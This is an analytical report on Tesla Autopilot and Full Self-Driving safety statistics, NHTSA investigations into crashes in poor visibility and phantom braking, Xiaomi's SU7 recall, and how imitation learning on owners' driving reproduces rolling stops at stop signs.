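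The defect was therefore weak driver monitoring, not training data. A link between biased training data and these crashes is *not shown*. Many of the frontal crashes involved an obstacle that Autopilot failed to handle, and a shortage of parked fire engines in the training data may be one reason, but NHTSA's findings don't explain the failures. The remedy changed the warnings, so its success or failure wouldn't be evidence about the data. A later investigation, EA26002, deals more directly with what Tesla's cameras can detect in glare and fog.

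### Which crashes reach Tesla

NHTSA was unsure how often Autopilot crashes, because Tesla does not learn of every crash, even severe ones. A car can send a crash notice only if it has mobile coverage and the impact has not damaged its antenna. Even then, Tesla mostly received data only for crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the mechanism in the bonnet that protects pedestrians. In federal data for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Most other carmakers probably knew less, since they relied mainly on customers' claims.

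The filter excludes minor crashes because no airbag fires, and some of the worst crashes because the car can no longer transmit. The engineering professor Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, mentions several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 crashes illustrates how this could affect a dataset. Restraints deploy in 18% of them, a rate chosen to match the federal figure for airbags.

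| Kind of crash | Crashes | Restraint fires | Notice arrives | Share of crashes | Share of notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed crash in a city | 700 | 28 | 28 | 70% | 19% |
| Collision on a motorway | 200 | 100 | 95 | 20% | 64% |
| Car leaves a rural road | 100 | 52 | 26 | 10% | 17% |

Training data drawn from the notices would include few of the most common crashes. A test set built from the notices would also be misleading. If an update halved city crashes, total crashes would fall by 35%, but the notices would fall by only 9%.

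Giving each city notice an importance weight of 25 and each motorway notice a weight of about two would correct this, but some kinds of crash may produce no notices. A 2,000 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by less than 2 km/h, which may not be enough to fire an airbag. The crash may then never enter the data unless the device in the bonnet fires.

Tesla now also counts minor collisions, in which the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds but no restraint fires. From January to October 2025, Tesla counted about 38,600 of these in manual driving in North America, compared with about 12,700 collisions in which a restraint fired, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators. Hitting the pedestrian in the example would still change the car's speed too little to be counted.

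Tesla also gets training clips from its upload triggers, and outsiders don't know what share comes from crash notices. NHTSA documented the gap in the notices, but any effect on a trained model is *not shown*.

### Who owns the cars and where they use Autopilot

Tesla owners are also not representative of drivers in general. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, compared 424 Tesla owners surveyed in 2018 with American drivers overall. The crash rates in the last column come from a large study of ordinary drivers.

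| Age | Tesla owners | US licensed drivers | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 0.7% | 12% | 1,413 |
| 25–39 | 12.1% | 26% | 531 |
| 40–54 | 29.3% | 28% | 501 |
| 55–74 | 47.5% | 27% | 604 |
| 75 and over | 10.3% | 7% | 1,059 |

The riskiest age group is almost absent from the survey, though the survey may overstate that absence because owners' teenage children can drive the car too. The survey also predates the Model Y, which Tesla says was the second best-selling vehicle in the United States in 2023–2024, excluding pickups, so today's owners are probably closer to the average driver. However, *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors* (Stinson, 2026) still describes the company's newer software as popular with older people.

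Road type makes a bigger difference. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, for 323,384 miles, much of it around Boston. Drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with a speed limit of 55 mph or more, but only 30% of their manual miles. An upload trigger that responded to Autopilot disengagements would therefore collect mostly motorway scenes. Any comparison of crashes per mile with and without Autopilot would also be skewed in Autopilot's favour, because motorways are safer, with no junctions or pedestrians.

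### Goodall's adjustment

From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for the miles its cars drove between crashes, without giving the number of crashes or the total mileage. Goodall used the reports from July 2018 through March 2021 to compare Autopilot with manual driving in Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on. On average, Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower.

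To adjust for roads, Goodall needed to know how much more often people crash off the motorway. The answer came from a study that recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After reweighting by age, they had 386 crashes per 100 million miles on motorways and 776 on other roads, a ratio of 2.01. If a share *m* of the miles is on motorways and the ratio is *k*, an observed crash rate *R* can be converted to the rate expected with the 28% motorway share in that study:

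R_adjusted = R × (0.28 + 0.72k) / (m + k(1 − m))

For Autopilot, with *m* = 0.93, this multiplies the rate by about 1.6. For manual driving, with *m* = 0.30, it changes the rate by only about 1%. These are some of the results, in crashes per 100 million miles:

| Period | Autopilot, as published | Autopilot, adjusted for roads | Manual, as published | Manual, adjusted for roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
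| July–September 2018 | 29.9 | 48.4 | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| April–June 2019 | 30.6 | 49.4 | 45.7 | 46.3 |
| July–September 2020 | 21.8 | 35.2 | 41.3 | 41.9 |
| January–March 2021 | 23.9 | 38.6 | 48.8 | 49.5 |
| Average of all 11 quarters | 27.6 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 49.4 |

The advantage shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 Autopilot comes out worse than manual driving.

The age adjustment works the same way. Based on crash rates by age, a group with the owners' ages would crash 0.92 times as often as the drivers in the recorded study, and a group with the ages of all licensed drivers would crash 1.02 times as often. Adjusting from the owners' ages to those of all licensed drivers raises Tesla's rates by 11%, to averages of about 49.5 for Autopilot and 54.8 for manual driving. Both rates rise by the same percentage, so the gap between them stays at 10%. The adjustment would matter in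 a comparison with the general public, but Goodall judged that comparison impossible because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

The 10% figure depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. At any ratio above about 2.3, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate would be higher than that of manual driving. Tesla's own data for manual driving in 2025 gives a ratio of about 3.5 for crashes that fired a restraint, though Tesla classifies roads differently from the MIT study. In the study of 3,500 drivers, airbag crashes were slightly more frequent on motorways than elsewhere, at 29 per 100 million miles compared with 26, but this reflects only about nine crashes. Goodall also had to assume that all motorway miles are equally risky, although drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the motorway. Road type could plausibly explain most of the published gap, but the data isn't enough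 to determine whether Autopilot was slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than manual driving.

*A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that Tesla revised its past reports in January 2023, saying it had removed duplicates and events in which no restraint deployed. Autopilot's crash rates fell by an average of 3.6%. Tesla also merged its two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features. The merged rate was close to the old rate without these features, and in 8 of 11 quarters it was higher than both old rates. It should have been close to the much lower rate with the features, because emergency braking switches on by default at the start of every drive.

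Over those 11 quarters, Autopilot's crash rate was 62% lower than that of manual driving under the new baseline, compared with 43% lower in Goodall's first study. Goodall considered missing data and different ways of classifying crashes as explanations for the larger gap, but could not confirm either.

### Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that also drives on city streets. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the newsletter Motorhead (2026), reports that in November 2026 Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions with FSD than with human drivers. A year earlier, Tesla claimed seven times fewer. Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint fires, and attributes it to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the collision.

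The dossier for European regulators gives better evidence than the headline claim does. It compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features, on each of four classes of road. Its table covers North America from January to October 2025.

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual, major collisions per million miles |
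|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Main through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Busier streets in towns | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

Over all roads, FSD's rate is 61% lower than manual driving's, and it is lower on every class of road. If FSD were used on the same mix of roads as manual driving, its rate would be 0.262, which is still 48% lower. Road type therefore explains much less of the difference than it did for Autopilot.

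Tesla acknowledges that the fleet figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that these could affect where owners choose to use FSD. The FSD figures also cover only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, which are newer than many of the cars in the manual group.

Selection would have to be strong to produce the remaining 48%, but owners can take over whenever a road looks difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that on each class of road some miles are ten times as dangerous as the rest, because of rain, darkness or heavy traffic. If these made up a fifth of manual miles but only a twentieth of FSD miles, FSD would look 48% safer even if it had no effect on safety.

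EVwire (2026) reports Tesla's figures for five European countries from April to July 2026, which show no FSD collisions in 26.0 million motorway miles. At the collision rate of manually driven Teslas, there would have been between eight and nine over that distance. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the gap could still partly reflect when owners switched the system on.

The comparison with all American drivers uses a different method. Tesla divides the miles driven by all vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. In February 2026 this gave one major collision every 660,000 miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). The government data has no matching split between motorways and other roads, so Tesla used the split from its own manually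 driven cars. The company calls that fleet reasonably representative because it has over three million cars across every state.

Tesla responds to criticism of this average by citing the comparison within its own fleet, which it calls "the most direct and statistically valid". It acknowledges that the national estimate could be too high or too low, and argues that the estimate only reinforces the fleet result. This is a fair defence of the dossier, but it does not justify advertising the weaker comparison with the national average.

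### What independent analysts found

The largest error analysts identified is the use of tow-away crashes as the baseline. Cars often need towing after crashes too mild to fire an airbag, so the national count includes many crashes that Tesla would not count. Tesla had earlier claimed a tenfold advantage for FSD and Autopilot together. Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan, a former NHTSA statistician, redid that comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for the national baseline as well, and the advantage fell to about threefold. This may slightly understate the advantage, because Tesla's count also includes crashes in which only a seat-belt pretensioner fired.

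Benedetti did not conclude that the systems were three times safer, because other problems remained, including the age of the cars. The average Tesla was 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of most makes have emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called the results misleading marketing.

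Koopman argued that the relevant baseline is a Tesla with its safety features on and FSD off. Using that baseline reduced FSD's motorway advantage in Tesla's November 2025 report from 5.9 times to 1.8 times. Teslas built before 2014 lack these features and are about as old as the average American car, yet Koopman noticed that they went 776,000 miles between major collisions off the motorway, compared with 505,000 in Tesla's estimate for the country. They may have better drivers, be driven in safer places or have crashes that go unreported. Any of these would undermine Tesla's claim that its fleet is representative.

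Another objection is that Tesla uses a five-second window, while the Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. In NHTSA's Autopilot file, staff closely studied 55 crashes in which the driver had accidentally overridden Autosteer, and 43 of them happened within five seconds of the override. Up to 12 could therefore fall outside Tesla's window, although this type of crash may not be typical of FSD.

Koopman concluded that the November report provided no useful information about FSD's safety, and that a fair comparison might find FSD either safer or more dangerous. Tesla's later dossier weakens his first conclusion because it gives crash counts and mileage for each class of road. It still doesn't show how the same drivers would have fared on the same roads in the same weather without FSD.

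The national comparison could use better baselines. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), at the robotaxi company Waymo, used police records from four states to calculate separate human crash rates for motorways and surface streets in several cities. Tesla could compare FSD with human drivers in those places if it published its mileage there and used the same definition of a crash.

Motorhead notes that the share of FSD miles driven off the motorway rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026. At 2025 collision rates, that shift alone would raise the average collision rate by about 7%. The newsletter also counted 414 airbag crashes off the motorway in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% on a year earlier, and 536 on motorways, up 160%. It argues that crashes are growing faster than mileage. But these federal counts cover Tesla's driver assistance in general,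 so dividing them by FSD mileage alone would not give a reliable rate.

In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require the missing information, including miles driven, road type and operating conditions. Their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) repeats many of the criticisms by Reuters and Koopman, so it is not separate evidence against Tesla's figures. The senators also object that Tesla is the only company that routinely withholds crash details. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised the same problem of redacted records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

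## Tesla and Xiaomi: driver assistance in glare, fog and night roadworks

The Autopilot investigation led to a recall over driver monitoring, but NHTSA's findings did not explain why the cars had failed to handle obstacles. Two other NHTSA cases are more relevant to that question. EA26002, still open in December 2026, covers crashes of Teslas using FSD after glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view. PE22002 covers Teslas that braked for no visible reason, and NHTSA closed it in June 2026 after reports had almost stopped.

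The contrast suggests that a consumer fleet works well for correcting faults that owners notice often, but poorly for those that few owners ever encounter. This is plausible, but other differences between the two cases could also explain the contrast.

### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after finding four crashes in the reports companies file under the Standing General Order. One of them killed a pedestrian, according to Electrek. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, identified by the time the evaluation closed. The agency closed it on 18 March 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the same day. The opening file for EA26002, which has the same title, covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, up from 2,410,002, and lists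 six more recent incidents for study.

FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it also sent its cars a degradation detection system, software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of the same kind, in each of which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

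If FSD loses track of the car ahead, the driver can still brake if warned in time. FSD can also brake without warning the driver, as long as it is still tracking the car ahead. When it neither tracks the car nor gives a timely warning, avoiding a crash depends on the driver noticing the danger unprompted. NHTSA wrote to Tesla on 2 July 2026 that the drivers may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

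The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" could mean that the driver would have received an earlier warning and still ignored it, and the analysis implies that the other six crashes would have happened anyway. NHTSA's concerns extend to the updated version, and in March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

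According to the July letter, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any studies of how the change affected drivers. Tesla may have found that the alert went off too often when nothing was wrong, and drivers learn to ignore frequent false alarms. But without a chime, a driver who is looking out of the side window won't notice the alert.

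### What Tesla said about its data

Tesla also told NHTSA that internal "data and labeling limitations" had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. It was not saying that it had trained FSD on badly labelled clips. NHTSA was worried that Tesla had under-reported crashes with FSD engaged for part of the period.

The admission still has some bearing on training, because a maker can't turn a crash into a training clip or a test for the next version if it can't find that crash in its own records. Tesla already receives no notice of most minor crashes, since airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police, and poor labelling would remove some of the crashes it does receive notice of.

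In its letter, NHTSA asks about the training data for two versions of the degradation detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and treats both as classifiers that Tesla trained on examples. For each version, it asks for the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and the number of examples in them that show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks for the dates on which Tesla expanded the data, the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, the score at which the detector triggers, and ten randomly chosen examples of every condition that triggers it.

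If these answers showed that the detector missed fog far more often than glare, and that Tesla had trained it on far fewer foggy images, a shortage of data would be a good explanation. But the counts alone could mislead, because fifty thousand images of glare don't help much if nearly all of them show the evening sun over a dry motorway and the crashes happened on wet roads at dawn. Tesla could find out whether missing data was the cause by retraining the detector with more of the kinds of images it lacked and running both versions on recordings from the nine crashes.

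Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the questions, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those to 23 September. The extension did not cover the question about the datasets. By early December, NHTSA had not published any answers, closed the case or announced a recall. Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential, so the number of foggy images may never become public.

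No one has yet shown a link between biased training data and the nine crashes. The crashes are consistent with a shortage of training clips, but nobody outside Tesla knows whether there was one.

### How much the cameras can see

The limits of the cameras could instead explain these failures. When a low sun shines straight into a lens, part of the image can turn uniformly white. If a stopped car is behind that white patch, the image contains no trace of it, so even a network trained on a million such images could not find it.

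Fog shortens the distance at which a camera can detect an object. A car travelling at 60 mph needs about 65 metres to stop if its software takes half a second to react and it brakes at 7 m/s². If the fog hides everything beyond 50 metres, the car will hit a stationary vehicle even if it recognises the vehicle as soon as it is visible. To avoid the collision, the car would need to have already slowed to about 52 mph. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would show how much of the problem comes from limited visibility.

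Tesla's own documents and statements suggest that the problem lies partly in the sensors. The company gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to the limits of driving by camera alone and has asked for the emails, tests and safety assessments behind it. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had eliminated the degradation caused by glare by developing "direct photon-counting". If that is right, the light reaching the sensor already carried some of the information needed, and earlier software failed to use it. Training on more clips processed in the old way would therefore have helped little.

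The camera's limits explain why the system missed vehicles better than they explain why it didn't warn drivers. Glare that whites out an image hides the vehicles behind it, but the white-out is easy to see, and a classifier can learn to recognise it. If the degradation detector failed on such images, its training data or threshold is a more likely cause than the lens.

Good examples for that detector are hard to collect because somebody has to decide when a view is bad enough to count. A driver who takes over in mist may have been unable to see or just nervous.

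### Phantom braking

PE22002 also involves Tesla's removal of radar. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners reported that their cars slowed suddenly with no vehicle ahead in their lane while cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was on. At motorway speeds, the cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many owners said this happened in sunshine, with shadows across the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

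Owners had sent NHTSA 99 of these complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, when the agency opened the case. The final count, with duplicates removed, was about 25,900, or roughly one report for every 27 cars. Most of the reports were complaints to Tesla, and NHTSA found no crashes.

The agency noted that some of what it saw in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A plausible mechanism is that a camera network sometimes mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and the car brakes because it no longer has radar data showing that the road is clear. This would be a change in the car's equipment, and sunlit shadows are so common that Tesla almost certainly had recordings of them. Any link to biased training data is *not shown*.

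Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. It closed the case on 29 June 2026, citing the low hazard to drivers, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

| | Crashes in poor visibility (EA26002) | Phantom braking (PE22002) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | About 3.2 million | 695,000 |
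| Incidents | 9 | About 25,900 |
| Owners' complaints to NHTSA | 0 | 1,182 |
| Crashes | 9 | 0 |
| Deaths | 1 | 0 |
| Status in December 2026 | Open | Closed |

### Do fleets correct the faults that owners notice?

The complaints row is the best evidence that they do. More than a thousand owners wrote to NHTSA about braking that hurt nobody, but the agency learned of all nine crashes from Tesla, crash reports and the media rather than from complaints. An owner whose car drives through glare without warning and hits nothing has no reason to complain, and may not realise that anything went wrong.

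The cars' own recordings probably have the same imbalance. When a driver presses the accelerator while the car is braking for a shadow, that marks when the error happened, and an upload trigger can easily detect the combination. When FSD misses a vehicle in glare, the driver may brake, which is also a usable signal, but only if the driver is watching the road and can see the vehicle, and the same glare is often in the driver's eyes.

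The crash and phantom braking totals, however, are weak evidence of which fault is more frequent. NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation", so the fleet must drive through them every day, but poor visibility rarely coincides with both an obstacle in the car's path and a driver who doesn't react. The nine crashes exclude the unknown number of times that drivers intervened when FSD failed, whereas the phantom braking reports include every slowdown that annoyed someone enough to complain.

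NHTSA also considers severity. It closed PE22002 because the braking was not very dangerous and kept EA26002 open because people had crashed, so the status of each case is a poor measure of whether Tesla has fixed the fault. Tesla began work on the 2024 update the day after reporting a single fatal crash, which suggests it was not neglecting the problem. A rare failure can get engineers' attention if it kills someone, but they may still lack enough recordings to fix it.

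The falling counts also don't prove that data from the fleet solved phantom braking. NHTSA observed that complaints had risen around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so part of the fall may reflect fading publicity. Its yearly figures begin in 2024, two years after the updates, so they can't show whether complaints dropped when the updates arrived. Complaints may also have fallen because some owners got used to the braking, stopped using cruise control or sold the car.

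One way to reduce complaints also makes a car more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet drives a billion miles and meets 100,000 shadows that look a little like obstacles and 100 stopped cars half hidden by glare. The software scores each one and brakes if the score is above a threshold.

| Threshold | Times the cars brake for a shadow | Stopped cars they fail to brake for |
|---|---|---|
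| Low | 5,000 | 10 |
| High | 500 | 30 |

Raising the threshold removes 90% of the false braking and triples the misses. If one driver in ten complains about false braking, complaints drop from 500 to 50. The 20 additional misses will add few complaints if drivers manage to brake in most of them. Better training data could reduce both errors, but a maker that counted only complaints could not tell that improvement from the dangerous change to the threshold.

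Nobody has shown that Tesla made this trade. NHTSA evidently considers it possible, because in its July letter it asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking related to poor visibility. Tesla had until 23 September to complete its answer, in which it must say whether it adjusted thresholds, added data or improved labels, and how the rate of misses changed. The answer could show whether the two cases are connected.

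### How far fleet size helps

Tesla argues publicly that its fleet is big enough to have collected data on every situation. NHTSA's letter quotes a company post saying that Tesla's cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". The agency asked Tesla whether the statement is accurate.

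The number of clips a fleet yields of an event is the miles it drives, multiplied by the event's frequency per mile and the share of occurrences that the cars capture and send. In a hypothetical case, if a fleet encountered a lorry shedding its load in fog once every 10 million miles, it would do so 100 times in a billion miles. If the upload trigger caught 5% of those occurrences, the maker would receive five clips.

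Five clips provide little training data and are even less adequate for testing. Even if the maker kept all five for testing and the new software handled every one, the software could still fail in as many as 45% of such events, because software with that failure rate would pass all five tests about one time in twenty. A better trigger would help as much as a bigger fleet. A maker with a tenth of the cars would also get five clips if its trigger caught half of the occurrences.

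Tesla's stated pace, though, is about a billion miles every five days, or some 75 billion a year. The same weak trigger would then collect about 375 clips a year. For hazards this rare, Tesla has a good argument, even allowing for the owners who share no data.

The argument weakens if the danger comes from many kinds of event, each much rarer. The following invented cases all have one hazard every 100,000 miles and the same trigger, which catches 5% of hazards. They differ only in how many kinds of hazard make up the total.

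| Kinds of hazard | How often each kind occurs | Average clips of each kind after 75 billion miles | Kinds with no clip at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once per 10 million miles | 375 | None |
| 10,000 | Once per billion miles | 3.75 | 2% |
| 100,000 | Once per 10 billion miles | 0.375 | 69% |

The last column gives e⁻ⁿ, the chance that a maker gets no clips of a given kind when it expects an average of *n* and they arrive independently. In the bottom row, the fleet encounters hazards 750,000 times in the year, but the maker still has no example of more than two-thirds of the kinds. Doubling the fleet would only reduce that share to 47%. The value of another billion miles therefore depends on how varied the rare events are, which nobody can tell from the mileage.

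A defender of large fleets can reply that a network doesn't need an example of every kind. If it has learned to stop for any solid object in its path, it can stop for a piano on the motorway without having seen one. Tesla makes a version of this claim in another post that NHTSA quotes, saying FSD can "interpret & adapt to unexpected scenarios in real-time". Such generalisation does happen, and it is the main reason driving software works at all outside its training clips. How far it extends has to be tested, and the tests need examples of their own.

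EA26002 poses a different problem for the claim about fleet size. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a day encounters plenty of glare, so if FSD failed to detect that glare was impairing its cameras, the cause was something other than a lack of exposure. Perhaps the triggers didn't fire, nobody labelled the clips, or the cameras hadn't recorded enough for labels to help. Driving another 75 billion miles would not by itself fix any of these problems.

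### Xiaomi's recall

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, started making cars recently, so its fleet is much smaller than Tesla's. In March 2025 one of its SU7 electric saloons crashed at motorway roadworks at night, killing three people, according to Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025).

Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars about six months later. China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced the recall on 19 September 2025, according to Taibo's *Partial vehicles with L2 assisted driving pose safety hazards* (2025), a translated copy of the notice. It covers SU7 Standard cars built between 6 February 2024 and 30 August 2025. Jiemian News' *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk* breaks the total down into 98,462 cars with two model codes and 18,425 with a third. These add up to 116,887, so the figure of 116,877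 in Ren's *Xiaomi recalls nearly 117,000 SU7 vehicles after fatal crash raises safety concerns* is probably a misprint.

According to Jiemian's English summary of the notice, some of the cars may show "inadequate recognition, warning, or handling in rare extreme scenarios" when the Level 2 motorway assistance is on, which raises the risk of a collision if the driver doesn't step in. The remedy was a free over-the-air update. As with the defect NHTSA alleges in FSD, the car may fail both to recognise a danger and to warn of it.

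The scenarios blamed in the recall are rare, and rarity would leave a model short of examples. The size of Xiaomi's fleet is also consistent with a shortage of examples. *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* (Wu, 2025) reports that the recalled cars were nearly a third of all the SU7s Xiaomi had delivered, which implies a total of a little over 350,000. If each drove 10,000 miles a year, together they would cover about 3.5 billion miles a year, one-twentieth of what Tesla states for its own fleet. At that mileage, the lorry that sheds its load in fog would give Xiaomi about 18 clips a year. The rate would have been lower in March 2025, when there were fewer cars on the road.

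The link between gaps in the training data and the defect is only an inference, and this evidence supports it weakly. A maker that wants its product to seem safe the rest of the time would also have reason to use wording like "rare extreme scenarios". Motorway roadworks are unusual on any one trip but routine across a national network, and they have also caused trouble for Waymo's robotaxis.

The recall also covers only the Standard edition. If Xiaomi trained the software for its other editions on the same recordings, a gap in those recordings should have affected those editions too, and the cause would more likely be the Standard's sensors or computer. The update doesn't show which explanation is right, since it may only make the car warn earlier or approach roadworks more slowly.

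## Tesla Full Self-Driving: learning from selected owners and their habits

A fleet may record glare, fog and night roadworks too rarely or too poorly. By contrast, Tesla has plenty of recordings of its customers at stop signs, but by its own account nearly all of them show drivers who don't fully stop. A model that learns from those drivers can become very good at imitating this illegal habit, and a larger fleet would only supply more examples of it.

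### The programmed rolling stop

Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs before the company trained a network to copy drivers. According to Hill (2022), Tesla introduced a "rolling stop" in October 2020 in FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* lists seven conditions for it: the driver had enabled it, the junction was an all-way stop, the car was moving at less than 5.6 mph, visibility was good, the car detected no relevant moving cars nearby, it detected no pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

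Owners enabled the "rolling stop" feature by choosing a driving profile called "Assertive", according to Motor Authority, citing Reuters. Tesla met with NHTSA about the feature in January 2022 and agreed to a recall, which covered 53,822 cars (NHTSA, 2022). An over-the-air update disabled the feature. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* states that the company knew of no crashes or injuries.

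Engineers chose the 5.6 mph threshold and the menu setting; a network did not learn them from recordings. The engineers may have been deliberately copying what drivers do, but this defect has not been shown to result from biased training data. The rule did rely on the car's perception, so if the car failed to detect a cyclist, it would roll through when it needed to stop.

A year later, recall 23V-085 again involved stop signs and covered 362,758 cars. According to NHTSA (2023), FSD Beta could enter a junction without fully stopping at the sign, go straight from a turn-only lane, or drive through a yellow light without due caution. Tesla acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* that these manoeuvres might infringe "local traffic laws or customs". The report's field for the cause contains only "NR".

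Tesla's *Over-the-Air (OTA) recall* describes a remedy that includes new logic for yellow lights. The logic weighs how hard the car would have to brake against how long it would take to clear the junction and how far across it would get before the light turned red. Tesla wanted the result to be more "human-like". It also changed how the car slows as it approaches stop signs, so that the manoeuvre would feel "more perceptible and natural".

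These are changes to rules and controls that people designed. Neural networks already detected the signs and lane markings, so gaps in their training data could have contributed, for example by causing a car to miss a turn arrow. But nothing in the recall links the behaviour to owners' driving habits, so that connection is also *not shown*.

### Why imitation copies the majority

Version 12 replaced most of the hand-written driving rules, including those for stopping at stop signs, with a network trained by imitation learning. Musk demonstrated it in a live-streamed drive around Palo Alto in August 2023. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports his claim that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had almost none of them.

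Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. Even so, at one junction the car slowed but drove over the painted stop marker without stopping.

The 0.5% figure comes from a remark during a demonstration, and it depends heavily on what counts as stopping. A car creeping at half a mile per hour looks stationary from the pavement, though its wheel sensors record movement. But imitation learning would face much the same problem if the figure were 5% or 10%.

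Suppose, for illustration, that drivers who stop fully reach 0 mph and all the others slow to 4 mph. The junctions look alike, and the network must choose one lowest speed for them. If training minimises the average squared error, the best choice is the mean of what the drivers did:

0.005 × 0 + 0.995 × 4 = 3.98 mph

A network that instead estimates the probability of each action and picks the most likely one will roll through every time. If it picks actions at random, in proportion to how often drivers took them, it will stop at one sign in 200. All three networks have learned what the drivers did, so better training on the same clips would not make them stop.

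One remedy is to give each full stop extra weight. With a weight of *w*, full stops make up this share of the weighted data:

s = 0.005w / (0.005w + 0.995)

The table applies this to a million clips of stop signs and shows how far the weights shrink the effective sample size.

| Treatment of the clips | Share of full stops | Lowest speed learned | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra weight | 0.5% | 3.98 mph | 1,000,000 |
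| Full stops count 199 times | 50% | 2.00 mph | 19,900 |
| Full stops count 3,781 times | 95% | 0.20 mph | About 5,500 |
| Rolling stops deleted | 100% | 0 mph | 5,000 |

With a weight of 199 on the full stops, the network crosses the line at 2 mph, a speed that none of the drivers chose. To get a real stop, Tesla would need to make the weight enormous or delete the rolling stops. Either way, the million clips would be only about as useful as 5,000. Stop signs are so common that Tesla's fleet could easily make up the loss, which supports the company's argument for fleet size in this case.

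Choosing the right clips of full stops is harder. Many drivers who stopped completely probably did so because another car was crossing or a pedestrian was waiting. If most of the clips show such stops, the network can learn to stop for traffic and roll through empty junctions, as most drivers already do. The training data needs full stops at empty junctions, which are even rarer.

A model trained on a random sample of American drivers would learn the same rolling stop, so selection bias is not the cause. Tesla has to bias its sample deliberately to avoid the behavior. The mismatch resembles concept shift, but it is between custom and law instead of between two countries.

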